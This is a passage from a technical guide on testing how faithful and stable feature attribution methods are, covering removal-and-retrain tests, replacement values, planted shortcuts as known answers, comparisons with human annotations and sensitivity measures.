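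Their second proof has a sign error. Their noise lies between 0 and 1, so it raises each feature by 0.5 on average, and the lowest deletion curve comes from starting with the smallest weight. The gradient's order is best only if the change lowers the features. Take the score $x_1 + 3x_2$ at (6,1), where the gradient ranks $x_2$ first:

| Change to a removed feature | Scores if $x_1$ goes first | Scores if $x_2$ goes first | Better order |
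|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | 9, 3, 0 | 9, 6, 0 | $x_1$ first |
| Lower by 0.5 | 9, 8.5, 7 | 9, 7.5, 7 | $x_2$ first |
| Raise by 0.5 | 9, 9.5, 11 | 9, 10.5, 11 | $x_1$ first |

The correction doesn't affect their broader conclusion. Even for a model this simple, no ranking is best under every replacement.

A good replacement would remove the information and keep the image natural. Picard and colleagues found that the fixed replacements that lowered the network's logits most also produced the least natural images. Several also didn't work as empty inputs, because a ResNet50 often predicted some class with high confidence when given an image made only of the replacement.

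An earlier study had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score so that the ranking of explanation methods would depend less on what replaces the removed parts of the input. But with 12 methods and 10 replacements, the ranking still depended on the replacement. Picard and colleagues think the earlier study found more stable results because it hadn't included replacements that remove a lot of information.

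### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is remove-and-retrain (ROAR):

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image, and rank the pixels.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times at each level, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels and for an edge detector.

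When features are removed in order of ranked importance, a faster fall in accuracy indicates a better ranking. The first test deliberately applied the worst possible ranking, with the informative features last, to artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

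The experiments tested 18 versions of attribution methods on three sets of photographs. The gradient, IG and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random pixels, and adding SmoothGrad didn't help. Two other ways of combining noisy gradients did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages their squares, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. The experiments required 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

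Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a different network from the one the attribution explains. This matters when features are redundant. In the earlier example, the model is $f = x_1$ and the data include $x_2$, an exact copy of $x_1$. An attribution of (1,0) is correct because the model never uses $x_2$. But if the analyst removes $x_1$ and retrains, the new model learns to use $x_2$ and loses no accuracy, so ROAR gives the correct attribution the lowest possible score. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing many levels of removal, because accuracy should drop sharply once every copy is removed. This can reveal the redundancy, but it can't show which copy the original network used.

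ROAR is a reasonable way to find out which parts of the inputs in a dataset carry information about the labels. Its results are poor evidence about a single network, and an auditor who has only the finished model can't run ROAR.

### Masks that give away the answer

The shape or position of the removed area can reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, and the test paints over it. A retrained network can then infer the object's side from the position of the paint, so accuracy doesn't fall and the good attribution scores poorly.

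They describe the leak with mutual information, written $\mathrm{MI}$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For an altered image $x'$, class $C$ and mask $M$,

$$\mathrm{MI}(x';C) = \mathrm{MI}(x';C \mid M) + \mathrm{MI}(M;C) - \mathrm{MI}(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The last term can cancel the second, but only if the mask can't be inferred from the altered image. A flat grey fill shows exactly which pixels are missing, so the second term remains.

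The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks without any pixel values. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

The remove and debias (ROAD) method makes the filled-in pixels harder to spot. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all their values together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the averaging.

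They ranked eight attribution methods in several ways and measured how well the rankings agreed, using rank correlation:

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
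| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining hardly changes the ranking of explanation methods when ROAD fills in the removed parts of the input, so Rong and colleagues skip retraining. Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

The agreement is encouraging, but all eight methods were variants of IG or Guided Backpropagation, and two tests can agree because they share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR and ROAD are both persistently biased towards blurry attributions. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels can stand in for a single missing pixel but not for a whole missing region. This bias also casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad in ROAR, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others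 removed pixels that were more spread out.

### Learned replacements and networks trained for removal

A generative model can fill the removed area with realistic content. This keeps the image natural but can restore the evidence the test removed, so the score depends on the generative model as well as the network. Picard and colleagues describe a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the test removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with new snow because the rest of the image shows a husky in winter. In another of their examples, two very different masks led to nearly the same reconstruction, so the attributions would have received similar deletion scores.

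Picard and colleagues instead search for an image that is empty to the network. They keep the strength of each frequency at the dataset's average and adjust the phases until the activations entering the last layer are close to zero. The logits then depend only on that layer's constant terms. This replacement gave a better trade-off between removing information and staying natural than the others they tried. However, it needs a separate search for every network, and the search may not find the best image. A photograph with pieces of such an image pasted in can still be an unnatural input for the network.

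*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists two newer approaches, F-Fidelity and GOAR, that also aim to make tests less sensitive to unnatural inputs. Its own test regenerates the input and compares the result with a random deletion of the same number of elements.

Developers can also train the network to handle missing input. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, a language model trained to reconstruct text in which a mask token hides some of the words. Replacing a word with that token during a test so gives the model a familiar kind of input. They call this condition validity. They also require agreement, which means the attribution predicts the effect of a removal to within a stated tolerance.

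Training with masks solves the main problem with the replacement, but it doesn't help explain existing models that were trained without them. Also, a model that has learned to reconstruct hidden words may infer a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The score can then fall only slightly even if the model used the word when it was present.

### Removing words from a language model's input

Deleting a word from a prompt shortens the text and shifts everything after it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations therefore substitute a fixed token to keep the length or the tokenisation stable. *Tracing the Evidence* uses the padding token, which normally fills unused space, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* replaces the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, with zeros. ReAGent, an attribution method, tries plausible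 alternative words, which keep the text fluent but introduce meanings of their own. For example, replacing "not" in "not good" with "very" removes the negation but also adds praise.

The analyst also has to choose what to measure. One option is to hold the original answer $y$ fixed and recompute its log-probability with the altered prompt $x'$:

$$\sum_j \log P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x')$$

Each answer token also depends on the answer tokens before it, which can reveal what the prompt no longer contains. Given the first half of a name, for example, the model may complete it without the prompt. The analyst can instead let the model write a new answer and compare it with the original. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* does this with a second model that checks whether the new text implies the original sentence. There, removing the supposedly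 important sentences had a limited effect for every attribution method, because the model could produce plausible text from memory. In such cases, a small change in the output doesn't show that the method picked the wrong sentences, since the model may not have needed any of them.

Template tokens, which mark where a user's message begins and ends, need separate treatment because removing one can disrupt the answer without showing anything about the evidence. *Tracing the Evidence* excludes them.

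Huang and Chan found another problem in a pair of measures called Soft-NC and Soft-NS, the "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These measures don't remove a fixed number of words. For Soft-NS, each word's attribution, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the probability of keeping its embedding; otherwise the software sets the embedding to zero. Soft-NC keeps each word with one minus that probability. If $H$ is the distance between the model's original and new probabilities for the next token, and $H_0$ is that distance with every word removed, then

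$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

Methods with higher average attributions keep more words in the sufficiency test and remove more in the comprehensiveness test. On film reviews, IG kept 18 words on average and random attributions kept 80. Random attributions scored higher on Soft-NS than IG did (0.132 versus 0.089), although they contain no information about the model.

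They solve this by raising every attribution to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average keeping probability is the same for all methods. For example, attributions of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 words out of 3 on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and keep 1.6. The test repeats this for target probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculates the area under the resulting curve.

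Huang and Chan applied the corrected measures to versions of Llama and Mistral, two families of language models, on five datasets. Random attributions now had the lowest average sufficiency on both models, and no method clearly led. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average comprehensiveness on both. But on the model where its lead was larger, the lead came from one dataset, BoolQ, where values were several times higher than on most of the others. Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55 over the other four datasets, while two existing methods each averaged 0.57. Some established methods had lower average comprehensiveness than random attributions.

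The methods beat random attributions only when the target probability was above about one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do the task or because the attributions put the top words in the wrong order. Their correction makes the comparison fairer, but it still sets embeddings to zero, so the inputs remain unnatural.

### Testing attributions to internal features

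Researchers can also remove or strengthen features inside a language model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites one layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. They trained two small classifiers, one linear and one nonlinear, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and used SHAP to explain the classifiers. They then increased each of 116 features in turn, a technique called steering, and measured how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

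SHAP partly recovered the size of the effects but not their direction. The rank correlation between absolute attributions and absolute effects was 0.26 for the linear classifier and 0.28 for the nonlinear one. For signed values, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically significant. SHAP, IG and a gradient method correlated much more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80 on the nonlinear classifier), so agreement between methods was a poor indicator of agreement with the measured effects.

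Chance differences between the test and background sentences explain the failure on direction more simply than a fault in SHAP does. For the linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation in the test sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both sets come from random splits of the same data, so the size and sign of this difference are mostly due to chance. The classifier's weights, which leave out this difference, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects. SHAP also explained the classifiers, while the test measured GPT-2, which may use the features differently.

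Xie and Al-Moubayed also removed features by setting them to zero. Many of the features were already zero in a given sentence, so removing them changed nothing. When they included those features, SHAP values for the individual sentence predicted the size of the effects much better than SHAP values averaged over the dataset. This advantage disappeared when they included only active (nonzero) features. The same problem applies to any removal test, so it's best to exclude features that already equal their replacement value, or to report them separately.

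### A recommended protocol

The weaknesses of the individual tests suggest the following procedure.

1. Fix the settings in advance. These are the score, the unit to remove, the number of steps, the inputs, and whether the ranking uses signed or absolute attributions. Signed attributions suit a test of evidence for one class.

2. Use at least three different kinds of replacement. For images, a mean colour, ROAD's neighbour-based fill and shuffled pixels would do. For text, they could be a mask or padding token, a zero embedding and plausible alternative words. One of them should differ from the reference that the attribution method used, since a matching pair can favour the method. Run the network on a fully replaced input as well, because a confident prediction there means that the replacement isn't neutral.

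3. Compare every result with random orders. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) found that the average insertion scores of SHAP and another method, MAPLE, were worse than random, which readers couldn't have seen from the scores alone. The random orders should remove pieces of the same size and shape as the real ranking does. Otherwise a smooth heatmap could win just by removing whole regions. Averaging 20 random orders per input reduces the sampling error to about 22% of that of a single order.

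4. Show the full deletion and insertion curves next to the random ones. Two curves with equal areas can differ greatly over the first 10% of removals, which is often the only part a reader will act on and usually the part with the most natural inputs.

5. If readers will use the sizes of the attributions, report infidelity too, separately for small and large removals.

6. Give intervals. For each input, subtract the method's area from the average random area, or the other way round for insertion, and then resample the inputs with replacement many times to get a 95% interval for the mean difference. The share of inputs on which the method loses to random is also informative, because a good average can hide many failures.

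ROAR is worth adding only when the question is about the dataset and there is enough computing power to train many networks.

If a method beats random removal orders under every replacement tested, that is some evidence for its ranking on that network and those inputs. If it beats them only with grey patches, the report should limit the claim to grey patches. If the better-scoring of two methods changes with the replacement, the results don't show that either is more faithful, even if the intervals are narrow.

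## Testing against a known answer

Removal tests infer what a network relied on from its response to altered inputs, and the result depends on the replacement value. Testers can also build a case where they already know what the network relies on, and check whether the attribution highlights it. They usually do this by planting a shortcut in the training data, such as a watermark that appears on images of only one class.

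1. Choose a shortcut that resembles the ones the real model might have learned.
2. Add it to the training data so that it predicts the label, and weaken any other evidence that predicts the label equally well.
3. Train one network on the altered data and another on the original data.
4. Confirm, by adding the shortcut to new inputs, that the first network relies on it and the second doesn't.
5. Compute attributions for both networks on inputs that contain the shortcut, with the settings planned for the real model.
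6. Measure how much of the attribution falls on the shortcut. It should be a lot for the first network and little for the second.

### Why the confirmation step is necessary

A network doesn't necessarily use an available shortcut. Suppose every photograph of one bird species has a watermark, and the species also has a distinctive beak. A network can reach 100% accuracy by using either. If it uses only the beak, a correct attribution assigns no importance to the watermark, but a test that assumes the network relies on the watermark will count this as an error.

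Published benchmarks contain this mistake. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) re-examines a test with pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the label. The test's designers had assumed that a correct attribution would cover only the background, but a network trained on those pictures was also highly accurate when it saw only the animal. The paper makes a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019). In that benchmark, objects pasted into scenes help to predict the type of scene, but a network could ignore the objects and use only the scene.

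The most direct way to confirm that a network relies on a shortcut is to add the shortcut to inputs and see whether the predictions change. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) add it to inputs that the network assigns to other classes and count how often the network switches to the shortcut's class. They treat the network as relying on the shortcut if it switches on more than 85% of these inputs, and as normal if it switches on less than 10%.

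Zhou and colleagues instead make the original evidence unreliable. In a two-class dataset, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the watermark according to the new label. Without the watermark, no network can have an expected accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the limit is 50%, so a network that gets 95% of 200 test images right is almost certainly using the watermark. With $r = 0.8$, the same accuracy still shows that the network uses the watermark, but it may also be using the bird.

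A network can also base its prediction on the absence of a shortcut. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, the network may classify an image as negative because the top has no watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution to either place as correct.

### Shortcuts planted in text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. In the simplest version, an invented token, #0 or #1, determines the label. In another, that token determines the label only if a second special token is present. In the last, #0 and #1 both appear and their order determines the label.

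The experiment used an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and BERT, a language model based on the newer transformer design. When every test example contained the shortcut, the networks trained on data containing it got at least 99.7% right, and those trained on the original data got 50%.

The main measure is precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut. It considers one token for a one-token shortcut and two for a two-token shortcut. The table gives the range over the datasets:

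| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| IG (logit, unknown-word or mask token as reference) | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
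| LIME (3,000 samples, unknown-word token as replacement) | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

The first two rows use the same gradients but summarize them differently. The gradient for a token's embedding is a list of numbers, which the analyst has to reduce to one. Taking the gradient's length (the square root of the sum of squares) found BERT's one-token shortcut 99% of the time, while taking the mean, which lets positive and negative values cancel, found it 41% of the time. A developer who had tested "the gradient" only on an LSTM would have learned little about how it works on BERT.

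For the two-token shortcuts, every test example contains both tokens, so a network that relied only on #0 or #1, or only on whichever came first, would also score 100%. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this by adding single tokens to some ordinary training examples, but the accuracy figures don't rule it out. Reliance on one token might explain why the gradient's precision on the LSTM is so close to 0.5, the score a method gets by always finding one of the two tokens. Deleting each token separately, in reviews whose sentiment contradicts the shortcut, would show whether the network needs both.

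### Artefacts planted in images

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on images of pairs of similar bird species. They made the labels completely random and then added one of five artefacts (a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue) to predict them. They analysed the 70% of networks that reached an accuracy above 95%. Since only the artefact predicted the label, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen on the altered region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution there when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random heatmap.

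This measure can give a noisy heatmap a low score even when the heatmap ranks the right pixels highest. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, and the 5 watermark pixels have an attribution of 1 each while the other 95 have 0.05 each. The watermark then receives only 51% of the total, although its pixels are the five highest-ranked. Precision is worth reporting too, especially if readers will look only at the brightest spots.

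The same study also tested attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a text network's summary of a sentence. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. The network's accuracy was above 97%, so it must have used the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

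### Scenes with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoid unnatural replacements by generating every image themselves. Their 50,500 images show 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The software can redraw a bird without its beak, and the training set includes birds with missing parts, so the network has already seen such images. They treat the fall in the logit when a part is removed as that part's true importance.

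In tests of 24 combinations of network and explanation method, the explanations tended to find the important areas, but none was good at showing how important each area was relative to the others. The ranking of the methods also changed from one network to another.

The "true" importance of a part here is how much the score changes when that part is removed. This is what occlusion measures, so the benchmark can put other methods at a disadvantage. For example, if the score is $2x_1 + 3x_2x_3$ and the input is (1,1,1), removing $x_1$ lowers the score by 2 and removing either of the others lowers it by 3, so the benchmark's answer would be (2,3,3). IG with a zero reference gives (2,1.5,1.5). This divides the 5 points correctly but reverses the ranking, so IG would get the lowest possible benchmark score. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes a simplified model that processes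 each part separately. Khakzar and colleagues point out a related problem: if either of two features is enough for the prediction, removing one changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero.

Newer benchmarks extend the idea beyond colour pictures. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) applied it to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in the nine methods they tested. *FunnyNodules* (2025) provides synthetic images modelled on medical ones, whose attributes the tester can control.

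### Networks with a known formula

A tester can also skip training and write the network's weights by hand. The network's formula is then known, so the confirmation step isn't needed. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach to unit tests in software engineering, which check one small piece of behaviour at a time.

One test network has features that add the same amount to every logit, so an attribution of a probability should give them zero. Another network responds to features whose value is 0, such as a heart rate of 0. Integrated gradients with a zero reference would always give these features zero attribution. The tests also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an attribution method.

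Handwritten networks are probably most useful for finding such errors. For a weighted sum of features, IG, occlusion and Shapley values agree if they use the same reference, so a wrong number points to a bug. For a product of features, they can legitimately differ, so a failed test doesn't necessarily mean the method is wrong.

Khakzar and colleagues use a real trained network and construct the input instead, as in their class-sensitivity tests. For example, they optimise a patch until adding or removing it doesn't change a class's score. Any attribution to that patch for that class is then an error.

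### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all of these tests, the tester knows what to look for. An auditor who suspects a particular shortcut hardly needs a heatmap, because they can test for it more directly by adding the shortcut to some inputs and rerunning the network. Heatmaps would be most valuable for finding shortcuts that nobody suspects, but the evidence that they can do this is weak.

Adebayo and colleagues planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They then compared heatmaps for tagged images with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. The table gives the similarity (SSIM) for a network that relies on the tag, followed by that for a network that ignores it:

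| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| IG | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The second number in each pair is often almost as high as the first, so the first is less impressive than it looks by itself. For the gradient on dogs, the second number is higher, so an auditor who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the network used it. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

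An attribution also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Adebayo and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing the two networks' heatmaps on untagged images, and concluded that the methods would not alert an auditor. Their figures don't clearly support that conclusion. For the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the heatmaps differed, but two normal networks from separate training runs might differ just as much. In any case, an auditor normally has only one network and so can't make this comparison.

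Their study with 200 people is easier to interpret. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, and some were warned about possible shortcuts. Without a warning, the median rating of a network that relied on a shortcut was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps. The heatmaps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the network. With a warning, the median for SmoothGrad was still 3. Only participants who used TCAV, a method that measures how much a network depends on concepts the user names, rejected it, with a median of 2.

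*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) searches a whole dataset for shortcuts. It ranks image regions by attribution in three models and tests how the rankings correlate, so nobody has to mark the shortcut beforehand. This seems more promising than asking people to spot something odd in individual heatmaps, though it requires the extra models.

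### Do the results carry over to real models?

Planted shortcuts are usually simpler than real ones. An invented token that always reveals the label is easy for a network to learn and for an explanation method to locate, whereas a network trained on real data may combine many weak cues. Failing to find a planted shortcut is therefore strong evidence against a method, much stronger than finding one is in its favour.

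Success on one benchmark doesn't reliably carry over to another. Bastings and colleagues' results changed with the network, the dataset and the shortcut. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, compared methods on eight datasets and found that scores on one dataset did not necessarily hold on another. Hesse and colleagues are more optimistic because some of their findings match earlier work on real images, but they also recommend testing on natural images.

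Some recent tests are more realistic because they vary the strength of the shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to an increasing share of the training images of dogs. As the share rose, the network misclassified more ships that had the patch, and more of the attribution fell on the patch. *Hide and Seek* (2026) used four shortcut rates and checked whether attribution to the real evidence fell along with accuracy on images without the shortcut. For the paper's own method, the two correlated at 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another.

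*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tested models that combine images and text, and confirmed for each input that the model had followed the planted shortcut. Its method flagged every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. However, the groups contained at most 15 inputs before filtering, and zero false alarms in 15 inputs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 18%.

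Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before analysing a real model. The developer trains a similar model that is guaranteed to use a known feature, then checks that the planned method highlights that feature. This is better than relying on a published ranking of methods, because the developer can use the same architecture, kind of data and attribution settings as in the real analysis. The dry run should ideally include faint shortcuts as well as obvious ones.

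### Comparing heatmaps with human annotations

Many studies use human annotations as the known answer, such as a box around an object or the words that people marked as evidence. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists 69 papers that use human annotations and 50 that use synthetic data. The pointing game counts a hit if the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside the annotated area. Tjoa and Guan, in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call it "extremely loose" because a single pixel decides the result. Other measures use the share of attribution inside the area, or the intersection over union (IoU) of the top-ranked pixels and the area.

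All of these assume that the network uses the same evidence as people. Suppose an X-ray has a hospital marker $m$ in one corner and a lesion that covers two patches, $a$ and $b$. A radiologist draws a box around the lesion. The network's score is $4m + a$, and all three features equal 1, so the score is 5. The faithful attribution for $(m,a,b)$ is (4,1,0). Compare it with an invented attribution of (0,3,2), which also adds up to 5:

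| Measure | Faithful (4,1,0) | Unfaithful (0,3,2) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Miss | Hit |
| Share of attribution inside the box | 20% | 100% |
| IoU of the top two patches with the box | 0.33 | 1 |
| Fall in score when the top patch is removed | 4 | 1 |

The unfaithful attribution scores perfectly on every annotation measure, even though it doesn't show that the network relies mostly on the hospital marker. The faithful attribution scores better only on the removal test in the last row. If the network had relied on the lesion, the faithful attribution would have scored better on the annotation measures too. A low annotation score can therefore result from an unfaithful explanation or from a network that relies on the wrong features.

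Sarpong and Commey note the same problem in text, where methods that do well on tests of the model's behaviour often miss the words that people marked as evidence. They value planted shortcuts because these provide a known answer about what the model relies on, which human annotations can't.

### Faithfulness and prior knowledge in brain imaging

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022), in *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, measured the plausibility and faithfulness of attributions on the same networks. The networks used brain scans to identify what a person was doing or feeling, such as moving their tongue or feeling pain, with average accuracies between 84.5% and 95.6% on three datasets. To measure plausibility, Thomas and colleagues compared the attributions with maps from a standard statistical analysis of the scans. To measure faithfulness,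 they counted how many voxels (the 3D equivalent of pixels) they had to set to zero, starting with the top-ranked ones, before accuracy fell to chance.

The rankings by agreement with the standard brain maps and by faithfulness were roughly opposite. The gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM agreed better with the maps, while IG, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation were more faithful.

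Redundancy is a good explanation for the difference between the attribution and the standard analysis. Neighbouring voxels tend to be active together, so a network may need only some of them. A faithful attribution marks only the voxels the network uses, while the standard analysis marks every voxel associated with the mental state.

But the removal test may have exaggerated the difference. All the methods that did well on it, including the gradient times the input, scale a voxel's attribution by its value or its distance from a reference, which tends to be an advantage when the test sets voxels to zero. The study therefore shows that in practice the most faithful methods aren't always those that agree best with prior knowledge, but not that there is a general trade-off between the two.

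Thomas and colleagues recommend the more faithful methods for understanding the network, and the gradient-based ones for studying the link between brain activity and mental states. The first recommendation makes sense, but the second is harder to justify because they chose those methods for agreeing with an analysis that already measures this link directly.

### What annotation scores can support

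An annotation score supports a claim about plausibility, which can matter in itself, for example if clinicians have to read the heatmaps. The score supports a claim about the network only if the attribution method has already passed faithfulness tests on a similar network.

Developers can also raise the score by training for it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared ways of training networks to avoid shortcuts. Training that directly constrained the attributions improved plausibility most clearly, but the changes that most improved the networks' behaviour did not necessarily improve plausibility the most. A rising annotation score therefore does not prove that a network has stopped using a shortcut.

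The report should compare the score with that of a simple baseline that ignores the network, such as a fixed point at the centre of the image, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. A report on an imaginary X-ray network might read: "The highest attribution fell inside the radiologists' box in 82% of 300 images, compared with 55% for a fixed point at the centre. This measures agreement with the radiologists. We also trained a network with the same architecture to rely on a planted hospital marker, and its highest attribution fell on the marker in 94% of images."

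## Measuring stability

An attribution that finds a planted shortcut in one run may look different in the next, or after someone adds noise too faint to see. It's best to test stability separately for four kinds of change, because a method can be stable under one but not another.

| What changes | Example | What a large change in the attribution may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | Faint noise | The model responds differently nearby, or the method exaggerates a small difference |
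| The method's seed or settings | Another random sample, a larger occlusion patch | Too few samples, or a different question |
| The model | Retraining with a new random seed | The new model uses different evidence |
| The conditions | A lower scanner dose | The model relies on something that the conditions affect |

### Small changes to the input

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the attribution for input $x$, and let $r$ be the radius, the largest change the test allows. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the attribution within that radius:

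$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\Phi(y)-\Phi(x)\|$$

The local Lipschitz ratio also divides by the size of the change to the input:

$$\max_{0<\|\delta\|\le r}\frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

Lower values mean more stability. If the input to the model $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$ moves from (1,0.99) to (0.99,1), a distance of only 0.014, the score is 1 at both points.

| Method (zero as reference or replacement) | At (1,0.99) | At (0.99,1) | Change divided by distance |
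|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1,0) | (0,1) | 100 |
| IG | (1,0) | (0,1) | 100 |
| Occlusion | (0.01,0) | (0,0.01) | 1 |
| Shapley value | (0.505,0.495) | (0.495,0.505) | 1 |

The Shapley value for $x_1$ at (1,0.99) is the average of the 1 point $x_1$ adds when it comes first and the 0.01 it adds after $x_2$.

The gradient switches where the two features are equal, so two points with different gradients can be arbitrarily close together. The ratio of the change in the gradient to the distance between the points therefore has no upper limit, even though the change itself never exceeds 1.41. The gradients of ReLU networks also switch abruptly, which is why Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity.

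The top-ranked feature changes under all four methods, so a test that compared only rankings would classify them all as unstable. The analyst should choose a measure that matches what readers will use, which may be the values, the ranking or the few highest-ranked features.

### Choosing the radius

The result can depend on the radius. The point (1,0.99) is 0.0071 from the line where the features are equal, so the gradient's max-sensitivity is 0 with a radius of 0.005 and 1.41 with a radius of 0.01. Software usually estimates the maximum from random samples, which can miss it. Only about 9% of the points within a radius of 0.01 lie across the line, so ten random samples would all miss that region 39% of the time. The report should therefore include the number of samples and results for several radii.

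A sensible starting point for deciding how much to perturb an input is the variation between repeated measurements of the same thing, such as two X-rays of one patient taken minutes apart. The analyst then has to check that the model still makes the same prediction, because even noise that looks harmless can change it. In *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), Kiourti, Singh and colleagues added random values between −0.05 and 0.05 to the pixels of an image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With values between −0.06 and 0.06, it misclassified 85%.

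The predicted probability could fall from 99% to 51% without changing the class, so it's better to check the class and also set a limit on the change in probability, then report how many samples exceeded it. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, and a test with random noise doesn't show that explanations can withstand this.

### Is instability the method's fault?

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two measures of a loan applicant's finances. Two almost identical applicants get the same score, but the most important feature according to the gradient is $x_1$ for one and $x_2$ for the other. One view is that the method has failed, since such a small difference between applicants can't justify opposite explanations.

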